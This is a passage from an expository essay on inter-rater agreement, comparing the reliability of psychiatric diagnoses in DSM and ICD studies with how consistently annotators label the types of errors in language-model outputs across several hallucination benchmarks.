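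A later study tested the criteria more fairly. In 1992 several developers of DSM-III and its 1987 revision, DSM-III-R, published results from seven sites where pairs of professionals interviewed 592 people. After several rounds of training and practice with feedback, the interviewers followed a structured interview built around the criteria. The average kappa was 0.61 for the 390 psychiatric patients and 0.37 for the 202 people from outside psychiatric care.

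Kirk and Kutchins conclude from this that reliability had improved very little in three decades. Their comparison has the same weakness as the one they criticise, because the studies behind the 1974 average of 0.52 involved different patients, clinicians and categories. But 0.61, achieved with every available aid, is hard to reconcile with the claim that DSM-III had solved the problem. The drop to 0.37 outside psychiatric care is also to be expected, even if the interviewers were equally careful with everyone, because rare categories tend to produce lower reliability scores.

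### The DSM-5 trials

The researchers who tested DSM-5 tried to correct these faults. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes trials at 11 academic centres. Staff screened consecutive patients and sampled extra people with the rarer disorders. They randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians who did not know of any earlier diagnosis. Each clinician interviewed the patient separately in the usual way, then completed a computer checklist of the criteria. The researchers included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, whom earlier trials had often left out.

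They obtained reasonably precise kappas for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children. Five kappas were between 0.60 and 0.79, nine between 0.40 and 0.59, six between 0.20 and 0.39, and three below 0.20. The table shows some of the adult results.

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | Houston 0.69, Dallas 0.63 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Mayo Clinic 0.73, San Antonio 0.27 |
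| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | Toronto 0.75, Houston 0.34 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | Mayo Clinic 0.76, UCLA 0.18 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Toronto 0.50, San Antonio 0.39 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | UCLA 0.42, Dallas 0.27, Houston 0.25, San Antonio 0.13 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | Pennsylvania 0.19, UCLA −0.04 |

The differences between sites matter as much as the averages. For bipolar I disorder, the 95% confidence interval for kappa was 0.57 to 0.85 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.08 to 0.44 in San Antonio, although clinicians at both sites used the same criteria. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences in overall site quality don't fully explain the variation either, since UCLA had the highest kappa for major depression and reached 0.80 for major neurocognitive disorder, but only 0.18 for the mild form. A kappa therefore depends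 on the clinicians and patients as well as the criteria, and a pooled value can hide that. The high kappa for PTSD comes from two sites that both treated military veterans, where more than 40% of patients had the disorder.

Major depression was the most surprising failure, since it is among the most common diagnoses in psychiatry and its criteria had not changed from DSM-IV. The result was also 0.28 in children. Regier and colleagues blame comorbidity, the presence of several disorders in one patient. If a patient meets the full criteria for PTSD, depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder, one clinician may record all four, while another may decide that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms and record only that.

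An invented example shows how much this can reduce reliability. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 veterans and agree completely about everyone's symptoms. Twenty veterans have PTSD alone, 30 have PTSD and also meet the criteria for depression, 10 have depression alone and 40 have neither. The first clinician records every disorder whose criteria a patient meets, so diagnoses depression 40 times. The second treats depression as part of PTSD whenever the two occur together, so diagnoses it only 10 times. Their kappa for PTSD is 1. For depression, they agree on 70 patients, against 62.5 expected by chance under the version of kappa that the DSM-5 trials used, which gives a kappa of 0.20. Both clinicians recognise depression in the same 40 patients and disagree only about whether to record it when the patient also has PTSD.

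An annotator faces the same problem when an error is both an outdated fact and a misreading of the supplied text. DSM-III dealt with it by ranking the categories and dropping the lower-ranking diagnosis, which tends to raise agreement. But Regier and colleagues report that a large population study in the 1980s found that a strict hierarchy would lose a substantial amount of useful clinical information. DSM-III-R and DSM-IV removed many of the exclusions for that reason. Some of the fall in kappa between the DSM-III and DSM-5 trials may therefore reflect a decision to record more about each patient.

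Comorbidity is probably not the whole explanation. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, argues that the criteria for major depression cover too wide a range of illness, from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. The criteria also omit anxiety, which often accompanies depression and makes antidepressants less effective. The DSM-5 committee tried to address this by proposing a separate category, mixed anxiety-depressive disorder. The new category gave clinicians two more distinctions to make, one from major depression and one from generalised anxiety disorder. They could make neither reliably, and agreement was at chance level.

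Some categories instead benefited from merging. The committee combined several older diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder, which reached 0.69, and combined alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence into a single diagnosis, which reached 0.40. These mergers may be clinically sound, but they also removed distinctions that clinicians could have disagreed about.

### How much agreement is enough

The argument over standards began before the DSM-5 trial results came out. In January 2012, Helena Kraemer (who defended kappa in the dispute over AC1) and her colleagues on the trials said that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous", 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They compared psychiatry with the rest of medicine, where two doctors who examined the same patient on separate occasions often did no better. Kappas were 0.36 to 0.60 for diagnosing anaemia from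 the lining of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for children's skin infections, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

Spitzer, Williams and Endicott replied that those studies did not set a standard. The skin infection researchers had called their own result poor. The DSM-III trial had reached 0.66 with separate interviews, so Spitzer and colleagues considered anything below 0.6 a cause for concern. In 1974 Spitzer and Fleiss had used an average of 0.52 to show that diagnosis was in trouble, but the new scale made 0.52 a realistic goal.

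But the DSM-III figure is a weak benchmark, for the reasons its critics had given. Only three diagnoses or diagnostic groups in that trial had at least 25 cases, and their kappas were between 0.54 and 0.65. An overall kappa is also a poor guide to any one diagnosis when the individual values differ so much.

If a share *P* of patients has a diagnosis, the probability that a second clinician will make it is kappa + *P*(1 − kappa) for patients whom the first clinician diagnosed and *P*(1 − kappa) for the others. About 30% of patients at the average depression site had major depression. With a kappa of 0.28, a patient who received that diagnosis once had about a 50% chance of receiving it again, compared with 22% for other patients. For PTSD, which about 44% of patients had, the figures are 82% and 15%.

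Kraemer's group had a point about rare disorders. If a disorder affects 5% of patients and kappa is 0.2, a positive diagnosis raises the chance of a second one from 4% to 24%. That helps a clinician decide whom to examine again, but it is nearly useless to a researcher who wants a group of patients with the same disorder, since three out of four would fail to qualify on a second assessment. The acceptable kappa depends on what the label is for, and research into causes needs a much higher one than triage does. When Regier and colleagues published their results in 2013, they called values from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" rather than acceptable.

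### Diagnosis in ordinary practice

Operational criteria spread beyond the United States. The World Health Organization included them in ICD-10, the tenth edition of its classification of diseases, in 1992, and Danish psychiatrists began using that edition in 1994. In *Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era*, Nordgaard, Jessen and colleagues (2016) checked whether diagnoses had become more uniform as a result. They compared discharge records for about 51,000 patients from 1980–1985 and 52,000 from 2001–2010 at five psychiatric departments in greater Copenhagen. The departments served similar populations, so if clinicians had begun applying the same rules, the mix of diagnoses should have converged across departments.

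The gap between departments in how often they diagnosed schizophrenia did not narrow. The share of patients with the diagnosis ranged from 10% to 19% across departments in the earlier period and from 19% to 28% in the later one. The largest discrepancy involved schizotypal disorder, a condition related to schizophrenia. One department gave this diagnosis to 7.6% of its patients in the later period, while none of the others exceeded 2.6%. Nordgaard and colleagues attribute this to the department's senior psychiatrists, who had trained under an advocate of the concept and had a long-standing research interest in it. Discharge records are only indirect evidence, because no two departments diagnosed the same patients, and hospital beds fell by more than half between the two periods. Still, it seems unlikely that patients with schizotypal disorder lived mainly in the district whose psychiatrists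 studied it.

In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) tested how often doctors agree on a diagnosis when they read the same case. They recruited 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries in Europe and South America. Each doctor received two of nine written cases at random and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses, some of which the researchers later merged into broader groups. The 1,902 answers gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

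With a written case, every doctor has the same facts, which removes information variance, so the remaining disagreement must come from how doctors interpreted those facts. Doctors agreed well on typical cases, with 94% recognising bipolar disorder, 92% obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 88% depression. Most of the confusion was about schizophrenia and related conditions. For one case that the researchers had written as schizophrenia, 41% of doctors chose OCD and 37% schizophrenia. For another, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. For a third, 54% chose schizophrenia and 25% bipolar disorder.

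Boberg and colleagues think many doctors focused on a prominent feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. ICD-10 already had a rule that would have resolved the dispute, a hierarchy in which schizophrenia takes precedence, but about two in five doctors did not follow it. The St. Louis group had written a similar exclusion for obsessive-compulsive neurosis.

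Experience made no detectable difference to agreement. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for both trainees and other doctors, and the differences were not statistically significant. Agreement also did not vary significantly with years in the profession. More practice evidently does not increase agreement if each person keeps weighing the symptoms in their own way.

Boberg and colleagues never told the doctors to apply operational criteria, so these results don't show that the criteria fail. The study measured how doctors diagnose by habit. *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* (2022) states that clinicians do not use operational checklists or structured interviews in everyday practice, which suggests that these doctors' habits are typical. A direct test would have given half of the doctors the criteria for each candidate diagnosis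 and required them to tick off every item.

The value of 0.48 also depends on the choice of cases. Four of the nine concerned schizophrenia or schizotypal disorder, which Boberg and colleagues included partly because earlier research had found schizophrenia hard to diagnose. Agreement would have been higher with more typical cases. But the short list of options and the merging of related diagnoses probably raised agreement, and the doctors who volunteered may have been unusually interested in diagnosis.

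The psychiatric evidence suggests that written rules can produce fairly good agreement when trained people apply them item by item, as in the 1992 study, where the average was 0.61. The rules help much less when people merely know that they exist. When one case fits several categories, people still often disagree unless the rules also specify which category to choose.

### Agreement without validity

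Clinicians can assess a sign reliably even if it does not pick out a group of patients with a shared underlying disease, a point Regier and colleagues make using fever. Two nurses with thermometers will agree almost perfectly about which patients have a fever. If fever were a diagnosis, its kappa would be higher than that of any category in DSM-5. Yet the patients might have influenza, malaria or an infected wound, and a doctor could not choose a treatment from the fever alone.

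Spitzer and Fleiss had stated the principle in 1974, when they wrote that a reliable classification may still be invalid, but "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". Low agreement shows that the labels are a poor guide to the underlying conditions, but it does not show that the conditions are the same. In the example of the 100 veterans, both clinicians recognised depression perfectly, and depression might well have a cause of its own. Their labels were unreliable because they followed different conventions for recording it. This harms any research that relies on the labels, since a study of the first clinician's depressed patients would include 30 people whom the second clinician would have left out.

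Researchers need evidence beyond clinicians' agreement to find out whether a category is valid. Eli Robins and Samuel Guze of the St. Louis group proposed five kinds in 1970. Surís and colleagues list them as a description of the typical symptoms and patients, criteria that separate the disorder from others, studies of whether it runs in families, laboratory findings, and follow-up of its course and response to treatment. Robins and Guze admitted that psychiatry generally lacked the laboratory evidence.

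Some of the Feighner criteria passed some of these tests. Guze and colleagues had developed the criteria for alcoholism in a study of convicted criminals. Those who met the criteria were more likely than the others to have relatives with alcoholism and to reoffend within three years. Eight or nine years later, 74% of them received the same diagnosis. The finding about relatives is good evidence because family history was not among the criteria, which covered behavior such as driving drunk and drinking until passing out.

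Follow-up evidence can be circular. The Feighner criteria for schizophrenia require six months of illness without recovery, which excludes patients who recover quickly. If the remaining patients still do badly years later, that is partly because of this exclusion. A researcher could mistake the effect of the duration rule for a discovery about the disease.

The criteria had little direct support. Kendler and colleagues know of no studies in which the St. Louis group tested the threshold of five symptoms for depression or six months for schizophrenia. In some cases the group chose items because clinicians could judge them consistently. It left "lack of guilt" out of the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, apparently because it was too hard to assess. This probably made the diagnosis more reliable, but whether it made the diagnosis more valid depends on how central lack of guilt is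 to the condition. The group handled the alcoholism criteria more carefully. Guze and colleagues found it hard to get trustworthy answers about how much and how often people drank, so they rechecked 96 existing diagnoses without those items and dropped the items only after finding that no diagnosis changed.

The St. Louis group called its rules "tentative" in the 1972 paper, but many later readers forgot this. Boberg and colleagues observe that people often treat diagnostic categories as stable entities with clear boundaries. In 2010, the psychiatrist Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called this error reification, meaning that people mistake a convention psychiatrists adopted to communicate with each other for a disease that somebody discovered.

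Assuming that each diagnosis names a distinct disease can obstruct research as well as confuse patients. When journals and funders expect scientists to recruit people who meet the criteria for one disorder, most of the evidence comes from groups defined by those criteria. If major depression contains several conditions with different causes, a study of depressed patients will average over them and find weak effects for each. Better agreement among clinicians would not help, because they would just group the same conditions together more consistently.

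This may be partly why the criteria have disappointed people who expected them to reveal causes. Nordgaard, Madeira and colleagues (2023), in *Psychiatric diagnoses*, write that the criteria did not deliver the promised advances in understanding and treating mental disorders. Four decades of shared definitions were not enough to produce those advances, but the categories may still be valid, since the brain is hard to study under any classification.

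The St. Louis group deliberately left assumptions about causes out of its criteria so that researchers could use them to test causal theories without presupposing one. Agreement on the criteria is therefore not evidence for any particular cause. Some psychiatrists have since concluded that research should stop recruiting by diagnosis. A study that admits only patients who meet the criteria for schizophrenia cannot show that the boundary with bipolar disorder is in the wrong place. The National Institute of Mental Health's Research Domain Criteria project looks for links between symptoms, genes and brain function regardless of patients' diagnoses.

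## Agreement when annotators classify errors that models made

Researchers who publish collections of model errors usually report how well annotators agree on the labels. Six collections from 2024 to 2026 cover summaries, legal research, general-knowledge questions, questions about images, and agents (programs in which a language model plans, searches and uses tools over several steps). Their kappas, reported or implied, run from about 0 to above 0.9. The studies differ in how hard the material was and in how the annotators worked. In four of the six, people checked or revised labels that a model or another person had proposed, which tends to raise agreement.

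### Labelling from the text alone

Magesh and colleagues ran the most independent of these tests, on legal research tools. Three people labelled the tools' answers, and a fourth then labelled a random sample of 48, spread across tools and question types. The fourth person had not discussed the task with the others, could not see their labels, and knew the rules only from the written instructions. The new labels matched the old ones on 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.77. Because the sample was small, the kappa is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.93 by a rough calculation.

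The three possible labels were correct, incomplete and hallucinated, so this kappa of 0.77 measures whether labellers agree that an answer contains an error, not whether they agree on its type. They first recorded finer codes, including "misgrounded" and, for answers that cite a nonexistent source, "fabricated". But the final label "hallucinated" covers both misgrounded and incorrect answers. If one labeller thought an answer got the law wrong, and the other thought it got the law right but cited the wrong case, both would label it "hallucinated" and count as agreeing.

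The rules also kept many unsupported citations out of the misgrounding category. For instance, Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court had established in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money. The court held the opposite. The answer cites a real case that does not support its claim, which is misgrounding in the broad sense. Because the claim is also false, the instructions required labellers to mark the answer incorrect without assessing its groundedness.

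Specific rules probably helped the fourth labeller reproduce the others' work. When an answer contained one claim without a citation and another with a bad citation, labellers had to record the more serious fault, misgrounding. For questions that asked for a formatted citation, any departure from the standard legal style guide made the answer incorrect, even a year that was off by one. These operational criteria are much like the psychiatric ones, including in how they rank categories when a case fits two.

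People who label summaries have found it harder to agree. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, mark the unsupported parts of 660 summaries by ten language models. The researchers made the task difficult on purpose by keeping only passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Detectors of this kind were less than 80% accurate on older collections such as RAGTruth, so the selected summaries were probably harder than average for people too.

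FaithBench labels errors by severity. An unsupported statement is "benign" if it is true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept, "questionable" if people could dispute whether it is an error, and "unwanted" if it is a clear and unwelcome error. A summary with no errors is "consistent". Annotators labelled individual spans, but the researchers measured agreement on whole summaries, giving each summary the worst label an annotator gave any part of it. Two annotators could therefore agree on a summary while objecting to different parts of it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for the two extreme labels, consistent and unwanted. It was 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with consistent ones, and 0.58 when questionable summaries were added as a third class.

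Agreement could fall from 0.748 to 0.58 even if the annotators judged equally well. Suppose two people read 100 summaries and agree that 30 are consistent, 30 are unwanted and 10 are questionable. Of the other 30, six are labeled consistent by one person and unwanted by the other, and 24 are labeled questionable by only one person. If these disagreements split evenly in both directions, kappa for the three labels is 0.54. If a researcher keeps only the 66 summaries that both people labeled either consistent or unwanted, kappa rises to 0.82. The 0.748 appears to come from a similar selection, which leaves out the summaries that people found hardest to judge.

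The alphas also appear to measure agreement after discussion. Annotators first worked independently and then met to resolve their differences, although the researchers encouraged them to keep their labels if they were confident. Bao and colleagues report that agreement could be as low as 0 before discussion and that discussion raised it substantially. They attribute the low figures to the difficulty of the task, since even experienced people overlook errors. If they are right, discussion helped, because an annotator who has missed an error will usually accept it once a colleague points it out. But discussion could also have persuaded annotators to adopt a colleague's view of borderline cases, and the final alphas don't distinguish between these two effects.

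The uncertain labels affect the benchmark's results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when the researchers counted only unwanted errors, but tied for seventh when they also counted questionable and benign ones.

### Labelling with a proposed answer in view

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 records of agents at work, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer. Ten annotators with graduate-level expertise in AI decided whether each record contained an error. If it did, they assigned one of five categories according to where the error arose: planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use or interaction with a human. They also named the earliest step whose correction would have led the agent to the right answer. This is closer to judging causes than anything in the other studies.

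Before any discussion, the annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether there was an error, 81.9% on its category and 77.9% on the responsible step. These are raw percentages, but the category counts allow a rough correction for chance. If annotators used the categories at the rates in the finished dataset, kappa would be about 0.98 for the presence of an error and 0.77 for its category. If they were choosing among the 14 subcategories instead, kappa for the category would be about 0.80. Chance adds relatively little to agreement on the step because a record has 7.6 steps on average.

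The 98.9% is little evidence of people's ability to find errors, because the annotators had the correct answer and only needed to compare it with the agent's. For the responsible step, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted worked solutions, language models used these to propose an explanation of what had gone wrong, and the annotators verified the explanation. Two people who see the same proposal can agree just by accepting it. If each accepted the proposed step in 88% of cases, independently of the other, they would agree at least 77% of the time.

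The annotators evidently did not accept every proposal, since they disagreed about the step in more than a fifth of cases. Their instructions also told them to trace each error back to its origin and attribute it to an earlier step where necessary. But these figures don't show how well the annotators would have agreed without the proposals. Hiding the proposals from half of them would be a simple test.

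Agreement on category was lowest for science questions (74.3%) and general assistant tasks (74.4%), and highest for tasks built around tool use (92.2%). This may be because an agent that mostly calls software functions can make fewer kinds of errors, so annotators can infer the category from the task.

Bekhouche and colleagues built a corpus of Arabic answers in which one expert in each of four subjects marked the spans that contained errors and assigned error types. Two trained research assistants then reviewed the finished records. Kappa between experts and reviewers was 0.92 for whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 for five broad types and 0.80 for the finer types within them. Experts and reviewers also largely agreed on where each error began and ended, with a character-level F1 of 0.88. The researchers calculated these figures before the experts ruled on disputed cases, so the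 figures avoid the problem with FaithBench's alphas.

Reviewers who check existing labels can approve ones they would never have chosen themselves. A reviewer who sees "citation mismatch" next to a span only has to decide whether that label is acceptable, while an annotator who starts with a blank record has to choose among more than 20 types, several of which may be acceptable.

Subject matter may also have raised the kappa for broad types. In the corpus, 92.6% of wrong spans in science answers and 79.8% of those in history answers are labeled as factual contradiction, while context inconsistency is the most common type for Islamic knowledge. A reviewer who ignored the answers and named the most common type for each subject would match the experts on about 70% of spans and reach a kappa of 0.41, by a rough calculation from the published shares. The actual reviewers did far better, but a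 kappa for each subject would show more clearly how well people distinguish the types.

In *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 labelled about 12,000 sentences from answers in English and Chinese, and people then verified and corrected its work. Each sentence received one of four labels: no hallucination, contradictory (the reference document conflicts with it), unverifiable (the document neither supports nor contradicts it) or no fact. People kept GPT-4's label 86.97% of the time, but this is not evidence that two people would choose the same label.

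*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used labels proposed by a model, but here people disagreed a lot. The paper studies models that answer questions about images and sorts their errors into 12 types, such as misreading text in the image, giving an object the wrong colour or making an arithmetic mistake. Google's Gemini 3 Pro marked the errors and assigned the types, and it had inserted some of the errors itself. Three annotators then judged whether Gemini's spans and types were correct in 100 samples.

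Two annotators each approved 80% of the samples, and the third approved 76%. The three pairs of annotators agreed on 76%, 74% and 66% of samples. Annotators who approve about four samples in five will agree on roughly two thirds of them by chance, so these figures imply kappas of only 0.25, 0.24 and 0.01. They also imply that all three annotators approved the same 54 samples and that all three rejected just four.

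A majority of annotators approved 86% of the samples, which Jin and colleagues take as confirmation that the labels are good. They have a point, because the test set averages 4.6 marked errors per sample, and presumably a single bad label was enough for an annotator to reject a sample. If mistakes were independent, an 80% approval rate for samples would correspond to about 95% for individual errors. But the annotators could not agree on which samples contained the mistakes, and people may not be able to assign labels consistently even when most of them find the labels acceptable.

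### Does agreement fall from presence to type?

The table puts the results together. Values marked "calculated" are rough estimates from the published percentages and counts. The others are the researchers' own.

| Study | Model outputs | What annotators judged | Agreement | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Legal answers | Presence: correct, incomplete or hallucinated | 85.4%; kappa 0.77 | Independently |
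| Bao and colleagues | Summaries | Severity: two extreme labels | Alpha 0.748 | Apparently after discussion |
| | | Severity: two merged classes | Alpha 0.679 | Same |
| | | Severity: three classes | Alpha 0.58 | Same |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Records of agents | Presence | 98.9%; kappa 0.98 (calculated) | With the correct answer |
| | | Type: five categories | 81.9%; kappa 0.77 (calculated) | With model-written suggestions |
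| | | Responsible step | 77.9% | With model-written suggestions |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | Arabic answers | Presence | Kappa 0.92 | Reviewing an expert's labels |
| | | Type: five broad types | Kappa 0.86 | Same |
| | | Type: finer types | Kappa 0.80 | Same |
| Jin and colleagues | Answers about images | Whether a model's spans and types were correct | 66–76%; kappa 0.01–0.25 (calculated) | Reviewing a model's labels |
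| Ji, Gu and colleagues | English and Chinese answers | Type: four labels | 87.0%, between GPT-4 and people | Correcting GPT-4's labels |

Comparing rows from different studies is not very informative. The legal answers and the agent records both have a kappa of 0.77, but one measures agreement on whether an error exists and the other measures agreement on its category. The annotators also had very different amounts of help. Comparisons within one study are safer because the material and the annotators stay the same.

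Only two of the studies report separate figures for presence and type, and in both, annotators agreed less on the type of an error than on whether there was one. In the Arabic corpus, kappa drops by 0.06 from presence to broad type and by another 0.06 to the finer types. In the study of agents, the calculated kappa drops by about 0.2 from presence to type. The drop may be smaller in the Arabic corpus because its reviewers saw a complete set of labels.

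The fall in agreement is probably due in part to the lack of a reference for error type. In both studies, people judged whether an answer was wrong by comparing it with a correct one, but they had nothing comparable for deciding whether the error was one of retrieval or reasoning. Better references can therefore improve agreement on whether an error is present, but would not necessarily improve agreement on its type.

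FaithBench shows a similar decline, but it concerns how serious an error is, or whether it is an error at all, which is the difference between the labels "unwanted" and "questionable". FaithBench also divides unwanted errors into intrinsic and extrinsic types, but none of its three alphas measures whether annotators agreed on that division.

By Krippendorff's standard of 0.80 for reliable data, agreement on error type looks fairly good in the Arabic corpus and borderline for the agents. But these figures also come from annotators who were shown suggestions. No study in the table had two people assign error types independently, without suggestions, and then reported how often they agreed.

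### Which types people confuse

Annotators tend to disagree about types that differ in how the error arose, or in how much they have to read to identify it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a wrong number in an answer about an image. One annotator may call it a numerical attribute error, meaning that the model miscounted or misread something in the picture, while another may call it a calculation error, meaning that the model read the picture correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. The HalluScope taxonomy puts the first under perception and the second under reasoning, but if the model only writes "seven" where the answer is six, the text fits both. The answer that named a former chief executive was ambiguous in the same way, because the model could have either misread the document or overridden it.

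The choice may be easier when a model writes out its working. An annotator who sees "3 + 3 = 7" has good reason to choose calculation error, at least as a description of the text. The written working may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

In the Arabic corpus, Bekhouche and colleagues found that the hardest fine-grained types to tell apart were unsupported claims, citation mismatches, wrong source attributions and over-specific additions. All four belong to context inconsistency, so confusing them lowers the kappa for finer types but not for broad types. The definitions overlap considerably. A citation mismatch links a claim to the wrong source, and a wrong source attribution credits a statement to a source that does not support it. An answer that cites a verse unrelated to its claim fits both definitions.

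One example in the corpus also contains errors of two broad types. Asked which verses of the Qur'an refer to shipbuilding and which prophet practised it, the model cited the wrong verses and named Moses instead of Noah. The researchers present this as a wrong source attribution. That label fits the verses, but naming the wrong prophet is an entity error, which belongs to factual contradiction. The corpus allows annotators to mark a separate span for each error, but this solves the problem only if both annotators divide the answer in the same way before choosing labels.

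Whether an annotator labels a claim contradictory or unverifiable depends on how much of the source they read. A claim that one paragraph neither supports nor contradicts may conflict with a sentence ten pages later. To deal with this, Ji, Gu and colleagues first gave GPT-4 a short excerpt, about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) for English. If the claim remained unverifiable because the search had missed the relevant text, they gave GPT-4 an excerpt six times as long. Two annotators who followed the same definitions but stopped reading at different points could easily assign different types to the same claim.

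Annotators who read the same excerpt may still disagree about whether it contradicts a claim. In an example from ANAH, a model wrote that the Persian mathematician Omar Khayyam was the author of "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The reference document's list of his surviving mathematical works includes "On the division of a quadrant of a circle" but not that treatise. The corpus labels the sentence contradictory and corrects the title, which makes sense if the model garbled the title of a real book. But because the list covers only surviving works, an annotator could argue that the document does not rule out a lost treatise, which would make the claim unverifiable. If no such book existed, the title could be a fabrication.

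The corrections to GPT-4's labels partly fit this picture. GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on 90.2% of sentences without hallucinations, 83.7% of contradictory ones and 75.7% of unverifiable ones. They agreed on only 28.7% of sentences in the "no fact" category, a label that GPT-4 often gave to sentences with ambiguous references or general summaries, but this category makes up only about 2% of the corpus. A model that the researchers trained on the corpus also had difficulty with contradictions. Of 181 test sentences that the corpus labels contradictory, it labeled 100 correctly, 32 as unverifiable and 49 as error-free. Annotators, whether human or machine, can therefore disagree about an error's type because one of them didn't notice the error.

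FaithBench's labels have a different weakness, because they depend partly on what the annotator already knows. Information that is not in the passage is labelled benign if it is true and unwanted if it is false. An annotator who knows the subject may recognise an addition as true, while one who does not may call it unwanted. In a pilot, the researchers found that many sports passages required knowledge of European terminology that their annotators lacked, so they removed those passages. This was a sensible way to get better labels, but it also removed cases where annotators would have disagreed.

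Contradictions can be benign too. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that states that water has a smell and a summary that states, correctly by ordinary standards, that it is odourless. An annotator who cares about fidelity could label this an unwanted intrinsic error, while one who thinks a reader would welcome the correction could label it benign. The definitions allow either label because they leave the annotator to decide what a reader would accept.

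### No separate figures for the four categories

None of these studies reports agreement between human annotators on fabrication, misgrounding, context misreading or outdated fact. The Arabic corpus comes closest for fabrication, which is one of its five broad types and accounts for 11.1% of the wrong spans. Its kappa of 0.86 covers all five types together and corresponds to raw agreement of about 92%. At that level, when one annotator chose fabrication, the other could have agreed anywhere from about 64% of the time, if every disagreement involved fabrication, to 100%, if none did.

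Two studies have codes relevant to misgrounding, but the legal study merged its own into a broader label before measuring agreement, and the Arabic corpus spreads misgrounding across several of its finer types. Context misreading roughly matches FaithBench's intrinsic errors and an AgentHallu subcategory (46 cases) for agents that misrepresent a document when summarising it. Neither has its own agreement figure. The closest figure is ANAH's 83.7% for contradictory sentences, but it compares people with GPT-4. It also combines answers from a model that had the reference document and one that did not, and only the first could have misread it.

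None of the six studies has a category for outdated facts, so annotators had to put them in other categories. The closest match is the Arabic corpus's type for date and temporal errors, but its definition covers wrong dates, durations and chronological order and does not mention claims that used to be true.

The legal study contains a real example similar to the chief executive case. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts apply the "undue burden" standard to state abortion regulations, but the Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022. The tool cited three articles in support, although all three discuss the reversal and one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The answer is an outdated fact, a misgrounding and, if the tool had the relevant parts of those articles in front of it, a context misreading. Magesh and colleagues counted it as a hallucination,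 and two people could agree with that label but assign the error to different types.

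## Inserted errors, supplied answers and missing agreement figures

Some collections report high agreement from annotators who chose labels without suggestions from a model or a colleague, but their designs made the work easier in other ways. In some, the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and in others the annotators had the correct answers in front of them. Many other evaluations do not report agreement figures, so the published ones may also be skewed towards high agreement.

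### Errors that researchers inserted

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from inserted errors, describes natural errors as infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to annotate. A researcher who inserts an error into a true text knows where it is and what type it was meant to be. The researcher can also produce enough examples of a rare type to avoid kappa's problems with rare categories.

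Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025), in *HalluVerse25*, built a dataset of this kind from Wikipedia biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish. GPT-4 extracted five factual sentences from each biography. A random generator picked one of three error types for each sentence, and GPT-4 rewrote the sentence to contain it:

- **Entity error:** a wrong person, place, date or object. The founder of an Indonesian party becomes the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan.
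- **Relation error:** a wrong verb or preposition. The tide of war turns "with" Japan instead of "against" it.
- **Sentence error:** an entirely false statement. A contemporary of Muhammad who had at least two wives instead wins the Nobel Prize for Physics.

Two native speakers of each language took a 45-minute training session. They then saw each original sentence beside its edited version and chose an error type, or 0 if the edit was ungrammatical or introduced no error. Kappa was 0.748 for English, 0.719 for Arabic and 0.805 for Turkish.

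*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to dialogue summaries and answers to questions, and added Hindi. Kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi.

These annotators could locate the error by comparing the two versions. People who have to find errors in ordinary model output often mark different words. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, analysed 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a collection in which several people marked the false parts of each output. They compared each person's marks with the text that a majority of the others had marked. The average F1 score was 0.653 when they counted matching characters, and 0.288 when a match required identical spans. Some differences concern only where an error begins and ends. In 22% of the pairs of annotations that differed, one person's spans lay within the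 other's.

The annotators of inserted errors didn't have to check any facts either. In one of the examples that showed GPT-4 how to insert an entity error, Neil Armstrong lands on Mars in 1969 in the "original" sentence and on the Moon in 2000 in the edited one. Both sentences are false, but an annotator who knows nothing about Armstrong can compare them, see that the place and the year have changed, and correctly choose "entity error", because the label describes the edit.

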